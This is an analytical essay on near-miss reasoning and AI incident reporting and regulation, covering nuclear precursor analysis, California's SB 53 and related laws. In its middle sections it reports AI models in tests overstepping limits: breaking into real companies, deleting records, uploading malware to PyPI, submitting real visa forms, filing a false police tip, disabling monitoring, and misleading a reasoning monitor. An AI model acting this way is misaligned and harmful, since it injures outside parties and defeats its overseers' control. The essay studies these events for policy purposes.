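The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's programme is more mathematical. Outside experts advised the commission in 1978 to study *precursors*, events that form part of a path to a severe accident, and it began in 1979. Its analysts take the failures in a real event as given and calculate the chance that the remaining protections would have failed too.

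Suppose a storm cuts off a nuclear plant's outside power, and the core will overheat only if both backup generators fail. If each fails one time in 100, independently, the chance of core damage is 1 in 10,000. If one generator was already out for repair when the storm came, the chance is 1 in 100. Both storms might end with power restored and nobody hurt, but the second was a hundred times as likely to damage the core. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts an event as a precursor if the chance of core damage was at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid down to a thin inner lining. The commission put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

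### How many near-misses make an accident?

If an industry has 20 near-misses a year, and each has a 1-in-200 chance of becoming an accident, the expected number of accidents is:

20 × 1/200 = 0.1 a year

That is one accident every ten years. The first number comes from counting, but the second is often a guess, and the result depends just as much on it:

| Chance that a near-miss becomes an accident | Expected accidents | Chance of ten years without one |
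|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | One a century | 90% |
| 1 in 200 | One a decade | 37% |
| 1 in 20 | One a year | Less than 0.01% |

If all three rows are equally likely, the average is 0.37 accidents a year, or one every 2.7 years, and nine tenths of that comes from the bottom row. An official who can't rule out that worst case should plan mostly for it, not for the middle row.

A clean record slowly helps to rule out the bottom row. After one year with 20 near-misses and no accident, its probability falls from 33 to 16 per cent. After ten such years it is almost zero, but the other two rows have probabilities of 71 and 29 per cent, so the official still can't easily tell them apart.

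The number of reported near-misses can be misleading. If people report only one near-miss in five, an industry with 20 reports a year has 100 near-misses. If reports double from one year to the next, the industry may have become more dangerous, or people may have become more willing to report near-misses.

In 1982, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used near-misses, or precursors, to estimate how often American reactors would have severe accidents. They found 169 precursors in records from 1969 to 1979 and estimated 1.7 to 4.5 severe accidents per 1,000 years of reactor operation. With about 70 reactors running, that meant a severe accident every three to eight years. The nuclear industry's own reviewers thought the estimate was much too high. The country has had no such accident since Three Mile Island, which could mean that the reviewers were right or that the changes made after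 that accident worked. The estimate was open to dispute even though the researchers had engineering drawings and failure records for the parts.

A cruder method assumes a fixed ratio between minor and serious accidents. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, an insurance company employee, wrote that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers drew this as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the small accidents at the bottom would reduce the deaths at the top. Heinrich's original files are lost, so nobody can check his figures. Fred Manuele, a safety engineer and one of the best-known critics, urged the profession to abandon the idea because many severe accidents have different causes from minor ones. BP's refinery in Texas City is the usual example. BP had taken its low rate of personal injuries, such as those from slips and falls,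 as a sign that the refinery was safe, but that rate did not measure the risk of an explosion like the one that killed 15 workers there in 2005.

The accident triangle has some predictive value. Yorio and Moore (2018) examined records from more than 25,000 American mining establishments and found that those with more minor injuries were also more likely to have a death later. Minor accidents seem to be useful evidence about major ones when the two share a cause, but otherwise a low number of minor accidents can be falsely reassuring.

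This matters for AI because people report many different things as AI incidents. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* mentions an AI agent that bought eggs when its user had only asked it to check the price. The purchase has a little bearing on whether agents go beyond their instructions, which is also how an agent might get into a power company's computers, but none on whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Adding up such different events and multiplying the total by a ratio would be meaningless.

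### Why people relax after a close call

Insulating foam had struck the space shuttle on many flights before a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. Managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who teach at Georgetown University's business school, wanted to know why people so often learn the wrong thing from near-misses.

In experiments published in 2008, people judged the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure only by luck. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that might wreck it. Some learned that earlier rovers had come through such storms unharmed.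 Most of this group drove on, while most of the others stopped. Everyone knew the odds of damage, so the earlier luck should not have mattered.

People can rationally worry less after a near-miss if a backup system worked as its designers intended, because that is some evidence that it will work again. But they would be mistaken to take the same comfort from an event that ended well by chance.

In later work with Matthew Cronin, Tinsley and Dillon found that people's response to a near-miss depends on how it is described. People who heard that a house had come through earlier hurricanes unharmed were less inclined to protect it against the next one. When the description made clear how close the house had come to harm, for example by mentioning a tree that fell nearby, the effect disappeared or reversed. A regulator who wants people to learn from a near-miss should therefore publish how close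 it came to causing harm, not only that nobody was hurt.

### The break-ins of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models had escaped from one of its closed test environments through a previously unknown software flaw. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that over five days the models broke into several outside computers and then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test.

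This prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three more break-ins, which it described nine days later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and discovered a fourth in August. All four happened during hacking exercises in which a model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's computer. The models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did have it because the contractor's test environment was misconfigured. They also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds before release.

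In the first case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional one. Over four runs, it took passwords and other credentials, got into a database with several hundred rows of real data, downloaded user data and deleted records. In every run, the model recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it continued the attack.

The second case worries Anthropic most. Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and uploaded it to PyPI, the public site most people use to install Python software. It needed an email address to do this, and it tried and failed to get money for a phone number to register one. Early on, the model had written that publishing such a package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. Fifteen real systems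 ran the package. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get into that company's database. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour.

In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the target as real. In the fourth, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

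The earliest of the first three incidents dated from April, so Anthropic took up to about three months to find them. The fourth happened in January and took about seven months to find, because the first search had missed the relevant records. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. When Anthropic contacted two of the first three organisations, neither had noticed the attack.

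Other testers had similar trouble. Britain's AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had gone beyond its task in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet. Meta confirmed the same month that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, CNN reported. In May, Google's Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three real companies. Google says the model stopped each time, but the company disclosed the episode only when the *Wall Street Journal* approached it, in or before September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

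### False forms

In October Anthropic disclosed a milder group of events. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that officials had processed none of them when the filings were discovered.

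Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and wrote in the tip form that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the police system flagged the tip as spam, for reasons officials did not explain, so it never reached the detectives. Anthropic found the tip 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

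Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also lists models that ran commands on outside servers and got around fees for data. The company says that the cases it has identified had "minimal real-world impact". That seems to be true, but it only describes how the cases ended. If the spam filter caught the false tip for an unrelated reason, such as the empty contact fields, then the detectives, and perhaps an innocent person who did match a description, were lucky. After these discoveries, Anthropic cut off all its internal tests from the live internet until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

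Most of the detail about near-misses in 2026 concerns Claude, because Anthropic searched hard and published a lot. This is weak evidence that Claude behaves worse than other models, since other companies may have searched or published less.

### Near-misses, accidents or badly run tests?

In July Anthropic called its first three cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. The models had been told that nothing was real, and Anthropic thought they had "arguably reasonably" believed it. On this reading, the remedy is also operational, namely disconnecting the cable.

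Anthropic withdrew this account in September, after running experiments on the records. Researchers restarted the models at various points in the attack and changed the evidence given to them. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned with a bias towards continuing, and that the company should not have inferred Claude's beliefs from its statements about them. Anthropic still thinks the attacks would not have happened if the test environments had been properly sealed.

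Both accounts can be right. Accident investigators rarely find a single cause, and at Three Mile Island a valve, an instrument and an undelivered warning all contributed. A badly run test explains how the models reached real companies, but not why one model attacked a company it had recognised as real.

Whether the events were near-misses depends on which accident one has in mind. The companies that lost data were victims of actual break-ins, and calling these near-misses would belittle their losses. None of the events came close to California's threshold for a serious accident, so they count as near-misses for one only if there is a believable path from what happened to something of that size. There is such a path for hacking, since a model that attacks the wrong company by mistake could equally attack a hospital or an electricity grid. It is much harder to see how the visa applications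 could lead to an accident that large.

A legislator would want to know how likely the worse outcome was, as nuclear analysts do, and Anthropic's experiments provide part of an answer. The research model in the third case stopped by itself, but this was largely luck, because it usually kept attacking when the researchers restarted it from earlier points. In a staged copy of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. The company is cautious about these figures, partly because the newer models always stated first that the situation was simulated.

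This is a precursor calculation, but it covers only one barrier. Nobody has figures for the other barriers, such as the chance that a wrongly chosen target would be a hospital, or that the hospital's staff would fail to contain the attack.

The safeguards on released models are another barrier, but the break-ins show little about them because the testers had switched them off. Anthropic later found that the filters on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three of the main attacks, and that the separate protections in its coding product would have blocked two. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's repeated statements that nothing was real misled the monitor too. This raises the worry that automatic counts of near-misses would leave out cases like this one.

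Unlike simulated failures, the break-ins show that models will take harmful actions against real systems without any instruction to attack them, over runs of between 10 and 34 hours. Such behaviour is therefore not limited to invented companies. Critics can still object that it occurred in exercises whose whole purpose was hacking, and Anthropic agrees that it is unlikely in ordinary use.

### The federal definitions

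On October 16, 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. The agencies are the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI. It defines two kinds of event:

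- In a *control incident*, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator has set, openly or implicitly, to define the task or keep humans in charge. The event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company.
- A *control near-miss* did not become a control incident, but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

In an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target, while in a control incident an AI system is the source. One event can be both. As Hoefer argues, the visa applications were probably only a control incident, because the model left its practice environment without hacking anything.

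A federal near-miss is much milder than a near-miss of a serious accident. An agent finding an open internet connection in a sealed test, before anyone has noticed, would probably be a control near-miss. If the agent uses the connection to enter a hospital's computers and leaves without doing damage, that is a control incident, though most safety engineers would call it a near-miss. Anyone comparing counts from different databases needs to check which meaning applies to each.

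The false police tip shows how much the definition leaves to judgement. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. Inventing a witness in a murder case surely breaks an implicit limit. It is less clear whether one tip in a spam folder is "significant", and the agencies leave a scale of severity to future work.

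The word "uninstructed" has a larger effect. The agencies treat an agent's actions as instructed if an outsider tricks it with hidden instructions or someone has deliberately built in a back door, so those actions don't count as the primary cause of a control incident. This distinction makes sense for engineers, who would fix the two problems differently, but it leaves out much of the misuse that legislators fear. For example, a person who nearly gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen has not caused a control near-miss. According to Hoefer, a White House task force is working on a broader process that also covers breaches and hacks.

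Much of the guidance seems to respond to what went wrong over the summer. Companies should limit agents to an approved list of network addresses, tell the agents clearly what is out of bounds, and expect them to find and exploit misconfigurations often. They should also give affected outsiders a way to report problems and be able to shut an agent down quickly. The last three practices cover notifying the affected parties, the government and the public.

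### Should a near-miss carry a penalty?

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near-misses as incidents and lists four uses for reports: preventing repeats, revealing new risks, checking safeguards and helping insurers set prices. According to Hoefer, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the think tank GovAI, recommends that governments extend reporting to near-misses and encourage early, candid reports. Candid reports are difficult to get because a useful one explains what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which a plaintiff or prosecutor could use in court. An advocacy group has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

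A rough calculation shows how strong the temptation to keep quiet can be. Suppose that reporting a near-miss will cost a company $10 million in lawsuits and lost business, and that if it says nothing, outsiders will find out one time in 20. A company that cares only about money will report if:

penalty for hiding it × 1/20 > $10 million

To deter concealment, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million. The 1-in-20 chance of detection is invented, but a low chance is realistic because the victims Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. A government could set the penalty that high or lower the cost of reporting. If a report could not be used in enforcement and cost the company only $500,000, a penalty of just over $10 million would be enough.

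This is the reasoning behind the pilots' immunity, and it is a good argument against fining companies for near-misses that they report promptly. It does not justify immunity for everything. Aviation excludes accidents and crimes, and a reporting system for AI companies could do the same. A company that reported the visa applications within ten days of finding them might then have escaped punishment, but one whose model had deleted a stranger's records would not have. The people whose data a model took should also be able to find out and claim compensation, whatever the regulator promises the company.

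The anonymity of the aviation reporting system will be hard to copy. NASA can protect a pilot's identity because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and anybody in the field could guess which one had uploaded malware to PyPI. Confidential reports from individual employees might work better, since a company has thousands of them, though few may know about a particular test.

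Who receives the reports also matters. NIST is not a regulator, so it could fill NASA's role fairly well. But the White House task force chose Emil Michael to design its process. He is a senior official at the Department of War, which buys AI from some of the same companies, and a company may hesitate to report a failure to a customer.

Secrecy also hampers the debate over early rules, because legislators and judges can't rely on near-misses that only three agencies know about. NASA deals with this by publishing its reports without the names. A reporting system for AI would have to publish at least the type of failure, what stopped it and how long it lasted.

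A reasonable compromise is to make reports compulsory for the worst events and protected for the rest. One supporter of a federal database told Bloomberg Government that companies should have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, while reporting near-misses could be voluntary. But the company decides which category an event belongs in, and at first it may not know. Anthropic, for example, changed its view of the break-ins within six weeks.

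Neither immunity nor penalties help if the company never finds the event. Some state laws set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic found the false police tip, and it could even reward a company for not looking. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic whether anybody had seen unusual traffic before July 23, whether the company or its contractor had kept network logs, and who was supposed to read them. A duty to keep such logs and search them regularly would be a process rule, and it would punish a company for failing to look, not for what it found.

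## Which binding AI rules have been written so far, and on what evidence?

Three American states and the European Union now have binding rules aimed at catastrophes from frontier models. The governor of Illinois signed the most recent of these on July 6, 2026, fifteen days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Legislators wrote all of these rules before the summer's near-misses became public, relying mostly on company tests, simulated failures and forecasts.

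California is the best case to follow, because its governor rejected one bill for lack of evidence and signed another exactly a year later.

### The bill California rejected

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut such a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill was partly a substantive rule, because it would also have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Its evidence was mainly forecasts, and its opening findings were about what future AI might have the potential to do.

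Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that the state should act before a catastrophe, but he would not accept a law without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He did not define the phrase. Presumably he wanted someone to measure the growth of dangerous abilities from one model to the next and base the rules on the results.

He complained specifically that the bill picked out models by their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it applied the same strict standards to a large model whether it was running something critical or doing the most basic tasks.

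Newsom's veto message contains no test results. He pointed to risk studies that federal and state agencies were still working on, and his worry about small models was as much a forecast as anything in the bill. Wiener called any suggestion that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", according to Gizmodo's *California Governor Vetoes AI Bill Aimed at Preventing Catastrophic Harms*. Still, it is reasonable to want better evidence for a law that can block a product, as SB 1047 could have, than for one that only requires paperwork.

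### The expert report and SB 53

Newsom asked a group of academics to supply the missing analysis. In June 2025 they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which draws on empirical research, historical analysis, and modelling and simulations. The report reviews other people's evidence, as the group ran no experiments.

The historical part covers industries such as tobacco and oil, where companies knew about the harm they were doing well before the public did. Their history is a good argument for making AI companies disclose what they know, but it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous.

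For that, the group relied largely on the developers. The final version noted that evidence that AI could help with biological and other weapons had grown since the March 2025 draft. Between the two versions, Anthropic had put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need for them. The group also discussed models that had deceived people in experiments. Simulated failures can't support a much stronger conclusion than the one the group drew. It described the behaviour as "currently benign" but also as "concrete empirical evidence" of something that might foreshadow future harm, according to Slashdot's *California AI Policy Report Warns of Irreversible Harms*.

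Whether this counts as a trajectory analysis is debatable. The group noted that the evidence was getting stronger but did not project how dangerous models would be in two or three years. It did not endorse a particular bill, and it avoided the most divisive parts of SB 1047, including the shutdown requirement. It mainly recommended rules that would produce more evidence, and legislators took up that recommendation. *SB 53 APCP Analysis July 2025* (2025), a paper for the Assembly's privacy committee, cited the evidence dilemma as a reason for the new bill.

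Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Its strictest duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and publish a report with each new frontier model they release. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which outsiders would otherwise know little about. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

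SB 53 still selects models by computing power, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Newsom had objected to this kind of threshold in 2024, so the expert report evidently did not settle that point. The bill places a much lighter burden on companies, though. It drops the ban on risky releases, the outside audits, the shutdown requirement and the state board. The evidence was somewhat stronger in 2025 than in 2024, but the lighter burden probably mattered more to Newsom's decision to sign.

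### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, that version forbade releases that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments, which became law in March 2026, removed that ban and brought the act "neatly into alignment with California", in the words of IAPP's *The New Frontier*. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the remaining differences, including a new state office to oversee the law, as minor but meaningful.

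Illinois also copied much of its law, SB 315, from the other two states, including the threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). But it adds a yearly independent audit, which neither of the other laws requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that break them. Models already on the market before the duties took effect have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

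The original European proposal of 2021 had no such rules. Legislators added them during the negotiations, which continued after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The Act's preamble lists the dangers they had in mind, such as easier access to biological weapons, powerful hacking tools and models that copy themselves. It doesn't cite any test showing that a model could do these things, so these were early rules based largely on expert judgement.

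The four rules below are law. The table lists their duties for the largest developers or, in Europe, for developers of models with systemic risk.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models; tell the state about risks from internal use | Much as in California, with a state oversight office | Much as in California, plus a yearly independent audit | Test models, including by attacking them; reduce systemic risks; secure models against theft |
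| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Evidence | The June 2025 report: company tests, simulated failures and the history of other industries | Mostly the same, through a text modelled on California's | Mostly the same, through texts modelled on California's and New York's | Expert judgement about future abilities |

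The three state laws share so much text that they don't represent independent judgements that the evidence was good enough. One expert report supplied much of the evidence for all of them. Illinois's audit requirement depends on little further evidence of danger. It addresses a weakness in the other two laws, which don't require anyone outside the company to check what it publishes.

The American fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, but only $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states. If outsiders discover one in 20 hidden incidents, the rate invented for the earlier calculation about near-misses, a $1 million fine adds only $50,000 to the expected cost of hiding an incident. A company that reports under these laws probably does so for other reasons, such as its reputation or its employees'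 willingness to talk.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. AEI is a think tank that generally favours free markets, which makes it a likely sceptic of such rules. Its support suggests that disclosure rules need much less evidence than stricter ones to win people over, but does not show that they work.

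China's rules are stricter in one respect and come closest to premarket approval for language models, since a company must register many public chatbots and pass a security assessment before offering them. A Chinese technical standard from 2024 calls for testers to ask a model at least 1,000 questions and find at least 90 per cent of the answers acceptable. Most of the standard is about political and offensive content, where that threshold could make sense. It would not work for catastrophic risks, because a model could explain how to make a pathogen in 100 of 1,000 answers and still pass.

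### What has SB 53 revealed in its first year?

SB 53 was supposed to ease the evidence dilemma by generating evidence. The law's first year is an early test of that idea and has produced little public evidence.

Many of the companies that have published safety frameworks did so before the law took effect. The law's main effect was to make these commitments legally binding. A court can now fine a large developer that departs from its framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

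The incident reports have been less revealing than expected because SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury from a loss of control or from the theft of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

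The 2026 break-ins injured nobody, and in the best-documented cases the models weren't trying to deceive their developers, so most of the break-ins probably fell outside the reporting duty. The year's most important evidence about models acting against real systems came from companies that chose to publish it, though Google did so only after a newspaper asked.

A later event comes closer to being a critical safety incident. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This could qualify if the agents used deception and the risk was great enough.

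Even a report the law requires may not be very informative. The statute, as reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, requires the form to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. It does not require the form to cover what caused the event or what kept it from being worse, which an engineer elsewhere would most want to know.

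The reports are also confidential. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish an anonymised summary until 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell how many reports it has received. The secret summaries of risks from internal use might be valuable to the few officials who can read them. (It would be a little strange if the law were working well and only a handful of civil servants knew.)

There are some signs that California has not learned enough about AI incidents. In November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, who enforces SB 53, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He accuses the company of withholding "the full universe of incidents" it knows about, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). He says it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published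 detailed technical and independent reports and will keep sharing information with Bonta's office.

As Boone describes it, the suit is based on public nuisance and deception. Those claims would have been available even if SB 53 had never passed. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, which would go far beyond a $1 million fine.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted most of this. The advocacy group warned before the law took effect that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Scott Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors, who wrote *Trust but Verify* for the Carnegie Endowment, are much more favourable to the law, but they too say that California still has to make sure the government receives enough information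 about serious incidents. (One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also helped lead the June 2025 report and now works at Anthropic.)

Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the duty to report depends on the disputed definition of a "serious incident", which centres on actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to property. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a site for sharing software. It has not said whether it told the European authorities about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

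Both laws were written to prevent catastrophes, but they mostly require companies to report incidents only after someone has been harmed. SB 1047 would have avoided this by requiring companies to report, within 72 hours, any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including one in which a model acted on its own without a user's request. Several of the break-ins might well have qualified.

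### Did the near-misses change California's decision?

On September 18, 2026, less than two months after OpenAI's disclosure, California Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*. It refers to AI agents that had worked, alone or together, to defeat security measures and hack other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It also mentions, without details, several apparent attempts by people to make biological weapons with AI products. In 2025 the expert group had relied on tests and history, whereas the order relies on real events. It describes all of them as "revelations" and none as filings under SB 53.

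The order did not impose any new duties on AI companies. It told a state agency to report by November 16 on four possible changes to the law:

- placing independent auditors inside the large developers' laboratories
- having outsiders verify the safety documents that companies file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover losses of control like those of the summer

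The agency worked with four outside experts, and the governor published the results on November 18. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. The state would set baseline safety standards instead of leaving them to the companies. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment, and officials could order a shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

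Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that companies would have to report a critical incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Whistleblower protections would also extend to contractors and former employees.

California would license auditors and might assign them to companies, so that a company couldn't choose a lenient one. An employee of METR told a state senate hearing that testers are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI laboratories. Aviation has a similar conflict of interest.

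None of these recommendations is law. Legislators can introduce new bills from December 7, 2026, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Two related bills did become law in September. One sets up certification for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. Both had been before the legislature since 2025, so the near-misses did not prompt them, though they may have helped them pass.

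The near-misses seem to have changed what Newsom was willing to support as well as when he acted. He vetoed compulsory audits and a shutdown requirement in 2024 and signed a law without them in 2025, but by November 2026 he was promoting both. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the September order as a revival of parts of the bill he had vetoed.

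But other things had changed besides the near-misses. The order mentions that company leaders were asking for stricter rules, which made such rules easier to support. Newsom is also widely expected to run for president, and he now contrasts his policy with Donald Trump's. Illinois had adopted compulsory audits before the break-ins became public, so that step didn't require a near-miss.

Most of the ideas were old, as Kingdon's account of policymaking would predict. SB 1047 had already included audits, shutdown and a broader definition of an incident. The main addition is limits on recursive self-improvement, which respond less to the break-ins than to companies' efforts to have AI build its successors. The evidence for that danger is still largely a forecast, which is weak support for a cap but reasonable support for making companies disclose their progress.

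### Federal commitments and bills

The federal government has no binding rule comparable to the states'. Its position began to shift before the break-ins, after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that red-team testing had revealed the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" since then among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing such risks. The voluntary testing order described earlier came within two months of the announcement.

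The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came on September 29, 2026, after the break-ins. It is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The accord includes some of the same measures as the Illinois law and would put them in place a year earlier, but a company that misses the deadline breaks no law.

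Congress has several proposals but has passed none. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Its sponsors must have written it before they knew of the break-in. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes duties much like those in the state laws. Large developers whose models exceed 10²⁶ operations would have to publish frameworks and report incidents, and the very largest would also have to hire auditors licensed by the Department of Commerce. The bill grew out of a wider draft called the Great American AI Act, whose rules for frontier models closely track the three state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California's expert report has therefore indirectly shaped federal proposals too.

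The main dispute is over *preemption*, which means that a federal law would override state laws. Bullock calls the Great American AI Act the best federal framework proposed so far for frontier safety, but thinks its preemption is so broad that the draft would do more harm than good. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the FRONTIER Act doesn't make preemption depend on the federal duties that would replace state law. If a court struck down the disclosure rules, perhaps on free-speech grounds, the state laws could remain blocked with nothing in their place.

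The same essay argues for passing reporting rules soon because today's models misbehave openly and seem to make little effort to avoid detection. Developers can train only against the misbehaviour they detect, which may leave them with models that hide it better. If so, a reporting rule passed in 2026 would produce better evidence than the same rule passed later. The rising rates of test awareness give this argument some support, though better monitoring could make misbehaviour easier to detect over time.

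All three states have prepared for a federal law by letting companies meet some state duties through substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Congress could therefore create a single set of paperwork without overriding state laws.

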